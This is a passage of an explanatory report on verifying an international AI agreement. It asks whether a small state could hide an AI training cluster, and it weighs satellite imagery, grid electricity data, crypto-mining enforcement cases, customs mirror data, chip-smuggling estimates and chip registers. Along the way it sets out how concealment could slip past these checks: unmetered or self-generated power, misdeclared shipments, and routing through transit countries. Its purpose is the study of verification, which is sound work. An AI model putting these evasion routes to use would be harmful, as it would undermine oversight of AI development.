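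A 10 MW cluster might add a few chillers to the roof of an existing data center or factory. The Federation of American Scientists warns that smaller data centers in existing commercial or industrial buildings may not show the distinctive features at all. To notice a change, inspectors would need older high-resolution images of the same roof, and few may exist for most buildings outside large cities.

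Satellite images can sometimes reveal the digging of an underground data center, but not the finished hall. Wasil and colleagues cite the Open Nuclear Network, a research group that used commercial images to reveal new tunneling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. Its analysts were watching a place already known for such work, however, and a tunnel in the example country could just as well belong to a mine or a hydropower plant. Seismic sensors can pick up vibration from underground machinery, but Koopmanschap and Barten explain that they have to be placed near the suspected site, so they are useful for confirming an existing suspicion.

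Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide. But they would not rule out, with full confidence, hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 in a state that is actively trying to conceal them. They base this on judgment, since nobody has tested it, and they say active concealment has been studied too little. If they are right, clear images of every new building in the example country would leave some doubt about the large cluster and more about the small one.

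## Would its electricity use give it away?

The large example cluster would draw 150 MW in a country with a peak demand of 600 MW, so the engineers who run the grid would almost certainly notice it. Inspectors could still miss it, because they would probably receive only national totals, months late, from a utility that the suspected government may own. The small cluster would draw 10 MW, which even the engineers might miss.

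Wasil and colleagues describe two ways to monitor electricity use. A verifier can obtain data that the grid already produces, by espionage if necessary, or install its own measuring devices. They warn that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. Economists have used existing data in a similar way, comparing China's energy consumption with its reported growth and suggesting that the growth figures were exaggerated.

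### The national electricity balance

Over any period, the electricity that enters a country's grid must equal the electricity that leaves it:

*Generation + imports = metered use + losses + unexplained use*

Lines and transformers lose energy as heat when current flows through them, but utilities seldom measure these losses directly. They subtract metered use, including exports, from supply, and the remainder includes physical losses, theft, meter errors and anything else unexplained. To separate these, engineers have to calculate how much the lines and transformers should lose.

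The remainder can be large. Paraguay's state utility, ANDE (2025), projected losses of 22.4% for 2025, falling to 15% by 2028. A year earlier, the Buenos Aires Times (2024) reported that ANDE was losing almost a third of the power it produced. The two figures probably measure different things, though losses may have fallen by about ten percentage points in a year.

Calculating the example country's electricity balance requires its average demand as well as its peak. Botswana is a reasonable model. According to a budget paper from the Parliament of Botswana (2026), the country consumes about 4,800 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year and has a peak demand of about 700 MW, so its average demand is 78% of its peak. At the same ratio, the example country averages 470 MW and uses about 4,100 GWh a year. Losses of 10 to 25% would then be 47 to 118 MW.

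The large cluster would draw more than that whole range. If losses were 15% beforehand and nobody metered the cluster, apparent losses would jump to about 35%. The small cluster would raise them to just under 17%, and a utility that doesn't know its losses to within two percentage points wouldn't notice.

A cluster with a meter would not add to the losses, because its electricity would count as metered use. The operator would have little reason to avoid paying, because electricity is a small part of the cost. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the small cluster would use about $9 million worth a year, compared with about $220 million for its chips. Inspectors therefore also have to ask whether total demand has grown for no clear reason, and who the largest customers are.

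If they ran all year, the large cluster would add 32% to the example country's yearly electricity consumption, and the small one 2.1%. In a country where demand grows by 2% a year, the small cluster would look like one more year of growth.

Yearly electricity totals can hide even the large cluster for a while. Its 29-day run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 104 GWh, or 2.5% of the country's annual consumption. If the cluster started up in December, that year's total would show little sign of it, and the next year's total would come out long after the run had ended.

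### The same clusters on real grids

The Southern African Power Pool (SAPP), through which the region's utilities trade electricity, publishes its members' peak demand. The table compares the two clusters with SAPP figures for the first quarter of 2026 (SAPP, 2026).

| Country | Peak demand | Large cluster, share of peak | Small cluster, share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesotho | 157 MW | 96% | 6.4% |
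| Eswatini | 248 MW | 60% | 4.0% |
| Example country | 600 MW | 25% | 1.7% |
| Botswana | 638 MW | 24% | 1.6% |
| Zambia | 2,439 MW | 6.2% | 0.4% |
| South Africa | 24,793 MW | 0.6% | 0.04% |

In Lesotho, the large cluster would nearly double electricity demand. The country had 78 MW of its own generation available at the peak and 130 MW of firm imports, about 100 MW less than it would need with the cluster. It would have to buy the rest from abroad, so the seller's records would also show the increase. Botswana had about 300 MW to spare and could have supplied the large cluster without buying more.

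In South Africa, as on any large grid, 150 MW would be too small to notice in the national total. Epoch AI (2025) put 30 GW at roughly 5% of average demand in the United States and 2.5% in China, so the large cluster would add about 0.03% to American demand and 0.01% to Chinese demand. National totals are therefore useful mainly for small grids, which many low-capability states have.

A national figure can also leave out a very large consumer. SAPP counts the demand of Mozal, an aluminum smelter in Mozambique, as part of South Africa's. Anyone who used the table to look for large loads in Mozambique would miss Mozal, even though everybody in the industry knows about it.

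### A steady load in hourly data

Electricity demand in most countries rises and falls with daily life. Suppose the example country uses 350 MW at three in the morning and 600 MW in the early evening. A training cluster runs day and night, so it adds the same amount to demand at every hour. With the large cluster, demand would range from 500 to 750 MW, and the night minimum would rise from 58% of the peak to 67%. The small cluster would raise it only to 59%.

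Night is the best time to look, because other demand is low and fairly regular. If demand at three in the morning normally varies by about 18 MW from night to night, a sudden rise of 150 MW is obvious, but a rise of 10 MW is not. Comparing monthly averages makes smaller rises easier to detect. If the nightly variations were independent, the difference between two monthly averages would have an uncertainty of about 5 MW, so a 10 MW rise might just be detectable. But a change of season could easily move the average by more than that, and if the cluster's owner installed the chips over several months, demand would rise gradually instead of suddenly.

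A flat load also has many possible causes. Koopmanschap and Barten list cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold-storage warehouses, smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. They conclude that a utility can see a steady 10 MW load but can't tell from its size that it belongs to an AI data center. In the United States, government energy statisticians had identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,300 MW. The example country would have far fewer candidates, perhaps few enough for inspectors to check each one.

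### Who holds the data, and how good are they?

The most useful data stay inside the utility. What the public can see is later and coarser.

| Data | Usual holder | Typical detail and delay | Use in a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand on the whole grid | Grid operator | Hourly or finer, immediate | Shows the large cluster starting up |
| Readings from substations and local lines | Utility | Hourly where meters exist | Can single out a 10 MW load |
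| Bills of the largest customers | Utility | Monthly | Name a cluster's landlord, if it pays |
| Cross-border flows | Grid operators on both sides | Hourly to monthly | Check imports against a second source |
| National statistics | Statistics office or regulator | Monthly or quarterly, months late | Show growth of tens of megawatts at best |
| World Bank and International Energy Agency series | Those organizations | Yearly, often more than a year late | Give a baseline from before the agreement |
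| Connection requests and transformer orders | Utility, regulator and manufacturers | Before the site opens | Give early warning of a large new load |

International electricity statistics rest largely on what governments and utilities report, so they are less independent than they look. New grid connections may be more revealing. Before supplying 150 MW to a site, a utility has to study whether the grid can carry the load, then build lines and install large transformers. Even a 10 MW site usually needs its own transformers.

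Statistics Botswana's *Electricity Generation and Distribution* is an example of a fairly good public source. The issue for the last quarter of 2025, published in April 2026, reports 751.5 GWh of generation and 313.6 GWh of imports, about 1,065 GWh in all, and breaks the imports down by supplier. All the data come from the national utility, and they cover only supply, with no figure for losses.

Over that quarter, the large cluster would have used about 331 GWh, or 31% of the total, and the small one 22 GWh, or 2%. Botswana's total was 141 GWh lower than a year earlier, so ordinary changes can be more than six times the small cluster's use. The text also misprints solar output as 3,989 MWh, when the other figures imply 33,989 MWh. That 30 GWh error is larger than the small cluster's use for the whole quarter.

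Imports alone are an even less reliable sign. Botswana imported 357 GWh less in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Daily News, and that drop is larger than the large cluster's use over the same period. A country that repairs a power station or opens a solar farm imports less regardless of how much electricity its customers use, so inspectors have to compare the sum of generation and imports. Peak figures also disagree. The 700 MW in the Botswana budget paper exceeds SAPP's figure from about the same time by six times the small cluster's demand.

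Satellites can check some of this. Night images record outdoor lighting, which shows which towns have electricity and where a blackout has struck, but not what happens inside a closed building. Watching power plants is more promising. Thermal images and exhaust plumes can show whether a coal or gas plant is running, and inspectors could compare the days it ran with the output the utility reports. This might expose an unreported 150 MW plant, but probably not a large plant producing 10 MW more than its owner said.

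### When the site makes its own power

Grid data can't show electricity that never reaches the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a weakness of power monitoring for clusters of every size, and they think American policies that encourage data centers to generate their own power may make this normal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a power source for a large cluster can be compact. A low-capability state is unlikely to have such a reactor, but gas turbines and diesel engines are widely available.

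But they need a lot of fuel. At a typical efficiency of 40%, generating 150 MW takes about 900,000 cubic meters of natural gas a day, which requires a pipeline, a gas field or a terminal for liquefied gas. Generating the same power from diesel would take about 900,000 liters a day, or 30 large road tankers. The small cluster would need only two tankers a day. In a country that imports all its fuel, customs records would include the large cluster's diesel, but the small cluster's might be mistaken for a mine's supply.

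Solar power needs no fuel, but it takes up land. If the panels average 20% of their rated output, the small cluster would need 50 MW of panels, plus batteries for the night. Satellites have already mapped commercial solar farms around the world. Hydropower is harder to check. A cluster beside an existing dam might draw electricity before it reaches the grid's meter. The grid data would then show only that the dam delivered less than the river should allow, which can also happen in a dry year or when a turbine breaks.

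On-site generation therefore moves much of the evidence from the utility's records to satellite images, where a site with turbines, fuel tanks or a solar farm is easier to pick out than a hall with a grid connection. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a building that looks normal from above may still draw an abnormal amount of power, or vice versa, so checking both images and power use narrows the list of suspects more than checking either alone.

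### How utilities have found illicit cryptocurrency mining

Utilities have years of practice at finding undeclared computers used to mine cryptocurrency. Miners run specialized machines that repeat a calculation in the hope of earning coins. Electricity is a major cost, so some miners steal it or run without a permit.

Malaysian authorities recorded about 14,000 illicit cryptocurrency mining sites in five years, according to The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025). They used drones with thermal cameras, handheld sensors that detect irregular power use, and complaints from neighbors, some of whom had heard recorded birdsong played to mask the machines' noise. The state utility put its losses at about $1.1 billion, or $79,000 per site. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, $79,000 would pay for a 90 kW load for a year, which is less than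 a hundredth of the small example cluster's load.

The utility also began metering the transformers that supply individual neighborhoods, according to The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining*. If a transformer delivers more electricity than the customers' meters record, someone nearby is probably stealing it. This check applies the national balance to a few streets, where even 90 kW stands out. An unmetered 10 MW cluster would be just as obvious on a local line that normally carries 20 MW. Theft continued despite these efforts and in May 2026 was still costing Malaysia an estimated 700 million ringgit a year, according to Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026).

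Kazakhstan noticed its cryptocurrency miners' electricity use in the national total. Consumption had grown by an average of 2% a year, but in 2021 it grew by 6.1%, and by 12% in the south, according to the Government of Kazakhstan. A later government statement, *Kazakhstan's power plants generated 114.3 billion kWh of electricity in 2021*, gives the total needed to convert the difference into megawatts. The four extra percentage points come to about 500 MW averaged over the year, which fits a load that rose steadily from almost nothing to 1,000 MW. A 1,000 MW load would be about 6% of the winter peak of 15,931 MW.

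Kazakh officials noticed the rise in electricity use from crypto mining but disagreed about its size. The energy ministry estimated 1,000 to 1,200 MW, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakh Government Calls for Increased Regulation of Crypto Mining Industry*. The grid operator, KEGOC, estimated 600 MW for registered miners and 300 to 400 MW for the rest. Local estimates quoted in bne IntelliNews' *How cryptocurrency mining froze a Kazakh city* exceeded 1,500 MW. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates is as large as the example country's entire peak demand.

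Once the government sent out inspection teams, they shut down 34 illegal mining sites in four regions in just three days in February 2022, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*. The sites had a combined capacity of 202 MW and averaged 6 MW, not far below the small example cluster. This is the most encouraging result for inspectors, though nobody knows how many sites of that size the teams missed.

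Iran's experience is less encouraging. Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran's power shortage* (2025) reports that the state power company, Tavanir, blamed miners for nearly 2,000 MW of demand in July 2025. National demand had fallen by 2,400 MW during an internet outage linked to the conflict with Israel, and Tavanir attributed the drop to more than 900,000 illegal machines going offline. That works out at 2.7 kW per machine, which is realistic, but the war may also have reduced demand by closing offices and factories.

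The authorities seized over 240,000 machines in the three years to March 2025, according to Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown* (2025). If Tavanir's figure for the outage is right, that is about one machine seized for every four still running. But many of the sites were tiny. In Alborz province, 26 sites contained 168 machines in total, or about 20 kW per site. A 10 MW cluster would be 500 times larger and should be easier to find. Tavanir looked for high electricity use and surveillance cameras, and offered rewards of up to about $2,300 for tips. It said sites in large industrial areas were especially hard to identify, and a 10 MW load would look most natural there.

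Few reports include how long a site ran before anyone found it. In Astana, three people ran 1,257 machines for two years at a site they presented as an engine processing center, according to Orda.kz's *Three Astana Residents Fined for Illegal Cryptocurrency Mining Operation*. At Iran's range of 2 to 3.5 kW per machine, the site would have drawn between 2.5 and 4.4 MW. Finding a site after two years would be far too late to stop the small example cluster's 41-day run. The true average time to detection may be even longer, because sites that nobody has found don't appear in the reports.

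### How mining differs from training

Cryptocurrency mining and training both draw steady power around the clock, so they look alike in hourly data. But each mining machine can work alone, so miners can scatter them among shops and houses and switch them off at short notice. KEGOC's *Operational report* records that the company cut miners' consumption by 202 million kWh in November 2021, equivalent to switching off 280 MW for the whole month. The accelerators in a training cluster have to work in sync, and they are too expensive to leave idle.

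Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that a site's power use rises and falls about once a second during training, because the chips alternate together between heavy computing and lighter communication. In their simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them, with a 1% false alarm rate. They have not yet tested the method on a real multi-chip site, and other machinery with a similar cycle can trigger false alarms. Hourly data are too coarse to show the pattern. The meter would also have to be at the suspected site, so it could help inspectors identify a known load but couldn't find a hidden cluster on a national grid.

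AI chips also cost far more than mining machines. In May 2024, Paraguayan authorities seized 2,738 mining machines at a site in Saltos del Guairá that had a direct, unmetered connection to the grid. CriptoNoticias reported transformers with a combined rating of 7,150 kVA, enough for about 7 MW, and machines worth an estimated $2 million. The small example cluster would draw a little more power, but its chips would cost about a hundred times as much. Its owner would probably pay the electricity bill, so searches for electricity theft, which have caught many miners, would not detect it.

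A government or utility that wanted the cluster there could also leave it out of the figures it reports. According to Narikbaeva's *Authorities Uncover KZT 9 Billion Illegal Power Supply Scheme to Mining Farms*, power companies in East Kazakhstan secretly sold miners electricity meant for households and public buildings for two years before the country's financial police and security service exposed them. The article gives the amount as 50 megawatt-hours, roughly a year's use for a city of 50,000 to 70,000 people. That is far too little for a city, and a constant 50 MW would fit better. If so, the load was five times that of the small example cluster.

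## Can trade records show that no accelerators arrived?

A low-capability state makes no accelerators, so every chip in a hidden cluster must have crossed its border. Another country's customs service will normally have recorded the export, and the suspected government can't alter that record. Trade records could also warn inspectors before a training run begins, since the chips have to arrive first. But customs services sort goods into categories much broader than "accelerator", and they mostly rely on the shipper's description of the contents.

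### What a customs code covers

Nearly every country classifies traded goods by the Harmonized System, an international list of six-digit codes that each country can extend with extra digits. Accelerators fall under several of these codes. A bare chip belongs under 8542.31, the code for processors and controllers. A chip mounted on a circuit board usually counts as a computer part (8473.30) or a computer unit (8471.80). A complete server falls under one of several codes beginning with 8471, depending on its design and how the customs service interprets the rules.

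None of these codes covers only accelerators. The processor code also covers chips for phones, cars and washing machines. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade statistics website OEC, still uses it as a proxy for AI chips, and uses 8471.80 as a proxy for servers. World imports in 2023 were $304 billion under the processor code and $35 billion under 8471.80. World Trade Atlas, another trade data site, warns that such codes can't separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs.

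The extra digits that countries add to product codes help only a little. In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh used a language model to identify the ten-digit American codes that cover products for building and running AI infrastructure. These products made up 23% of American imports in 2025. The category is good for measuring a boom, but it includes far more than accelerators. Other countries' extra digits also differ from the American ones, so inspectors would have to repeat the work for each exporting country.

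A shipment's value per kilogram may be more informative than its customs code. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms. At $25,000 a chip, it is worth at least $1,500 per kilogram, several times the figure for a typical laptop. Customs records often include both weight and value, so inspectors could look for goods declared as computers that are unusually expensive for their weight, although this would also flag some other data center equipment. The small example cluster would need 875 such servers, weighing about 114 tonnes, which one or two large cargo planes could carry. The large one would need 12,500 servers, weighing about 1,600 tonnes.

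### Comparing both sides of the border

A state that wanted to hide a cluster could leave the chips out of its import statistics. Inspectors can check for this with mirror data, which set the exports that other countries report sending to a state against the imports the state itself reports:

*Unexplained gap = partners' reported exports + freight and insurance − the state's reported imports*

A positive gap, where trading partners report more exports to the state than it reports as imports, suggests that goods arrived without appearing in the state's figures. Analysts should also check whether the partners' exports are unusually large, because the two sets of figures will match if the state openly records the servers as computers.

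Export and import records can also disagree when both sides report honestly. Exporters list the last destination they know of, while importers usually list the country where the goods were made. A server that goes from Taiwan to Singapore and then to the example country may therefore appear as an export to Singapore in Taiwan's records and as an import from Taiwan in the example country's. Comparing totals across all trading partners helps only if Singapore reports the re-export. Much of the trade of Botswana, Eswatini and Lesotho passes through South Africa, with which they share a customs union, so an exporter might list South Africa as the destination of goods meant for any of them.

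Free zones are another source of error. Goods can be held in these areas, often next to ports and airports, without formally entering the country, and many states leave such goods out of their import statistics. Timing matters less, since a server sent by air in December may count as a January import but will still be recorded. Import values, unlike export values, usually include freight and insurance, but these would add less than 1% to the value of something worth $1,500 a kilogram, a much smaller distortion than a false invoice could cause.

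Many small states publish their trade figures late or not at all, and governments may omit military purchases from them. Taiwan, a leading exporter of AI servers, appears in UN-based statistics only under "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified), so inspectors would need to use Taiwan's own data.

Juniewicz's 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found a large discrepancy in mirror data on servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is 18 times the value of the small example cluster. The records don't show what was inside the servers, and some of the gap may come from the ordinary errors above.

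In that case the importing country recorded more than the exporting one, probably because the traders' legal risk was on the export side. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so Chinese buyers had less reason to disguise them. With a hidden cluster, the host would have the stronger reason to conceal the shipments and the exporter might be acting legally, so inspectors should see more recorded exports than imports. If both sides had reason to conceal the shipments, there might be no gap at all.

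### What the example clusters would add to imports

At $25,000 per H100-equivalent, the large cluster would require $2.5 billion of imports and the small one $175 million. Scher and colleagues give a slightly higher price for 2025, about $31,000 per H100-equivalent.

Botswana imports roughly $7 billion of goods a year, and Lesotho and Eswatini roughly $2 billion each. The World Bank's *Malaysia Trade* puts Malaysia's 2023 imports at $265.6 billion, and OEC puts its computer imports that year at $3.35 billion, or 1.3% of the total. The table assumes the same share for the three small economies, which is probably too high because Malaysia has a large electronics industry. The clusters may therefore stand out more than the table suggests.

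| Country | Large cluster, share of yearly imports | Small cluster, share of yearly imports | Large cluster, multiple of computer imports | Small cluster, multiple of computer imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesotho or Eswatini | 125% | 9% | 100 | 7 |
| Botswana | 36% | 2.5% | 28 | 2 |
| Malaysia | 0.9% | 0.07% | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The large cluster would be obvious in any of the small economies, even in total imports. In Botswana, the small cluster's effect on total imports could be mistaken for an ordinary good year, but it would triple computer imports. Even if the owner spread the chip purchases over three years, computer imports would be about two-thirds higher than usual in each year.

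A rise of that size can have an innocent cause. For example, giving $500 laptops to 350,000 schoolchildren would cost as much as the small cluster. But at two kilograms each, the laptops would weigh around 700 tonnes, about six times as much as the servers, and people would have seen them in the schools.

The price per unit of computing power is also falling as chips improve. In the largest American smuggling case, described below, the $2.5 billion of hardware had the computing power of about 141,000 H100s, or less than $18,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price the large cluster would cost about $1.8 billion and the small one about $125 million.

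How soon inspectors would notice a shipment depends on which trade statistics they use. The OEC page appeared in March 2026 and covers trade only up to 2023, so a cluster could have finished many training runs before its chips showed up there. Taiwan publishes monthly statistics much sooner, and the press was discussing its April 2025 exports by May 12. An inspector who followed them could notice a shipment two to six weeks after it left. The small cluster's 41-day run could start only once the chips were installed, so inspectors could plausibly get a warning before it ended, but only if someone was watching exports to a country that normally buys almost nothing.

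### Taiwan's server exports to Malaysia

Taiwan's exports of "computer systems" to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) puts Malaysia's GPU imports for the first four months of 2025 at $6.45 billion, more than the $4.88 billion for all of 2024.

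The increase is obvious, but its exact size is less clear. TrendForce reports $2.40 billion for March 2025, about $530 million more than Tom's Hardware, although both cite Taiwan's official trade data. The difference is three times the value of the small example cluster.

Analysts could conclude that Malaysia was receiving expensive computers on a scale that suggested AI servers. If all $6.45 billion of these computers were AI servers, at $25,000 per H100-equivalent, they would have held about 260,000 H100-equivalents. Headlines called the goods GPUs, but the category covers whole computers, some of which may have contained no accelerators.

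The trade figures couldn't show where the servers ended up. Notebookcheck reports that regulators and analysts were unsure whether Malaysia was supplying its own cloud industry or passing the chips on to China. Nvidia's accounts didn't settle this, because the company reports revenue by the customer's billing address.

Both explanations now look partly right. The gap Juniewicz found suggests that many servers moved on to China, but Malaysia also has very large data centers. The US House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that the Chinese company ByteDance was using about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a local build-out worth more than $2.5 billion. That is around 80,000 H100-equivalents, close to the large example cluster in size and price. The build-out is a commercial project that the press has covered openly.

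Malaysia also shows how quickly the method becomes less effective as legitimate trade grows. A $175 million shipment would have been 50 times the monthly total of Taiwan's exports in March 2023, but 6% of the total in April 2025.

### How many accelerators escape the records?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced accelerators to China since 2022, giving smugglers a strong reason to evade the restrictions. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low end would fill nearly three large example clusters, and the central estimate would fill 94 small ones.

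Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. For the first estimate, it added up allegations from prosecutions and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for allegations that may be wrong and for undiscovered smuggling raised this to about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells, which gave about 700,000.

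The first route depends heavily on how much smuggling is eventually detected. Epoch AI assumes between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It says the evidence doesn't allow a confident choice within that range. Even 25% would be too high for inspectors to use, because it includes cases that investigators uncovered long after the chips had moved.

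The American think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Based on the sellers' stated stocks, about 100,000 H100s were on offer, as many as in the large example cluster, though CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable. The table shows CNAS's overall estimate for 2024 beside two estimates that extend through 2025.

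| Estimate | Chips smuggled to China | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not independent. The analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025, which probably restates Epoch AI's count of 466,000.

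Individual cases are better evidence that shipments as large as the example clusters can move under false papers. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. Epoch AI estimates that those servers contained about 80,000 chips. However, the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. According to the House committee's summary, the scheme used dummy servers and fabricated documents to deceive auditors.

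Two other cases involved about as much hardware as the small cluster. Operation Gatekeeper led to a guilty plea and two arrests announced in December 2025. The defendants allegedly exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, which warehouse workers declared as "adapters". A search of customs codes for computers and processors would miss chips declared this way, however carefully inspectors compared both sides' records. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with trying to order 750 servers worth $170 million for China through front companies in Thailand.

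Detailed shipping records also miss a lot. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data for export records that named restricted Nvidia chips. It found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Their total value is less than half a percent of the gap Juniewicz found for Malaysia alone. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips that the documents named.

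Physical checks can find accelerators even when the shipper has misdescribed them. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers with AI chips, declared as computer parts, in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that officers stopped another shipment in October, worth $12.2 million and declared as electric components.

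The small example cluster would take about 14 shipments of that value, and the large one about 200. If customs officers had an independent 1% chance of opening each shipment and recognizing its contents, they would have a 13% chance of finding at least one shipment for the small cluster and an 87% chance for the large one. At 5% per shipment, those chances would rise to 51% and almost 100%. Nobody has measured the true rate, and a customs service under orders to let the shipments through would find none.

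### Destinations and transit points

In a state where imported chips usually stay, inspectors can add up imports since the relevant accelerators first went on sale and subtract recorded re-exports. The remainder should still be in the country. If the example country has never traded in servers, that total should be close to zero, and a hidden cluster imported under accurate descriptions would stand out.

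The same sum can be badly wrong for a transit country. Someone who relied on Malaysia's records for 2024 and 2025 would count $3.2 billion of servers as still in Malaysia when they had reached China. If these were all AI servers, they would amount to 128,000 H100-equivalents at $25,000 each, enough for a large cluster. The sum would also miss any chips that officially left the country but stayed.

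According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia could locate the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as possible smuggling, though it acknowledges that perhaps none were diverted. Customs records alone can't narrow down how many were diverted, but sellers' records or a chip register might.

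Governments have started to watch the known transit countries more closely. Malaysia now requires a permit to re-export American AI chips. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some buyers with American parent companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). License applications would give inspectors another record to compare with the customs data, but the rule doesn't cover every country, so a shipment to the example country might not need a license.

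A cluster's owner could also buy chips that had already reached a transit country. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* describes a Chinese reseller that advertised 80 servers with Nvidia B300 chips in October 2026. The reseller offered to deliver them from Malaysia through Hong Kong to Russia "or any other country by agreement". The advertisement doesn't prove that a sale took place, but if such servers went to the example country under a false description, Taiwan's records would still list Malaysia as their destination. Inspectors might notice that chips were missing from Malaysia but not know which country to search.

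## Can chip makers and equipment suppliers account for what they sold?

Customs officers see an accelerator once, under whatever description the shipper gave it. Its manufacturer knows the model, the serial number and the first buyer. If inspectors could follow every accelerator from the factory until its destruction, they wouldn't need to search the example country, because they would know that all the chips were somewhere else. The account is a subtraction:

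*Chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips located − chips retired*

A chip counts as located once someone has confirmed where it is, and as retired once someone has confirmed its destruction.

### How small the gap would have to be

Manufacturers have made tens of millions of H100-equivalents. Suppose the total is 30 million and inspectors manage to account for 99% of it.

| Entry | H100-equivalents |
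|---|---|
| Made | 30,000,000 |
| Located | 27,700,000 |
| Retired | 2,000,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 300,000 |

The missing 1% would fill three large example clusters or 43 small ones. It still sets a useful limit, because no country's undeclared cluster could contain more than the missing chips, which here total 300,000 H100-equivalents. To rule out a large cluster everywhere, inspectors would have to reduce the gap below 100,000 H100-equivalents, or a third of 1% of all chips. To rule out a small one, they could lose track of no more than about one chip in 4,300.

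Until the gap is that small, a worldwide account can't rule out an undeclared cluster in any one country. The missing chips could be in the example country, in a warehouse in China or in a landfill. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling into China alone is more than twice the gap in the table. Sales records would at least give investigators a place to start, because they would show who last held the missing chips.

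A small percentage error in a large entry can hide many chips. Overstating the count of located chips by 0.5% would hide about 140,000 missing ones. Inspectors could make this error by counting some chips twice as they moved between sites, although matching serial numbers would prevent it. Retired chips are harder to check because their owners often had no reason to keep proof of destruction. If 5% of the two million retired chips in the table still worked, those 100,000 chips would be enough for the large cluster.

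### The few firms that supply passes through

Counting chips as they leave the factory is easier because few factories make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of accelerators, according to Scher and colleagues. TSMC makes most of them using versions of a single manufacturing process, which probably only two or three of its plants support. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an accelerator.

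ASML's records could show where a plant for the most advanced chips might exist, but not how many chips the plant makes. Memory makers' records could provide a second count of accelerators. An H100 contains 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so 100,000 of them contain 8 million gigabytes. If memory makers had delivered that much more than the reported accelerators could hold, inspectors would have good reason to look for an unreported batch. They would also need to count the parts that fail factory tests. In a year when factories made 10 million accelerators, an error of one percentage point in the reject rate would amount to 100,000 accelerators, as many as in the large cluster.

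Growing Chinese production makes it harder to account for every chip. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain, and Huawei's Horinger campus alone may already have about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's records don't include Huawei's sales, and TSMC's don't include chips from Chinese plants. If China joined the agreement, the MIRI draft would put those plants under the same monitoring as TSMC's and halt accelerator production wherever monitoring wasn't feasible. If China didn't join, inspectors could only estimate how many chips it made, and they would have no seller's record of any that went to the example country.

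It is also unclear which chips to count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that gaming chips might one day contribute to a large training run if someone could pool enough of them. An account limited to data center accelerators would miss gaming chips.

### Registers and audits

A chip register is a record of who holds each accelerator and where, updated at every sale or move. In the MIRI draft, governments must submit the type, quantity and location of the chips in every covered cluster, with serial numbers where available. They must give 14 days' notice before moving any accelerator, even within the country, and wait for approval from the agreement's technical body, whose inspectors may watch the move. When a chip crosses a border, both governments must coordinate the route and receipt with that body. Inspectors could therefore notice within weeks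 that a shipment had never arrived.

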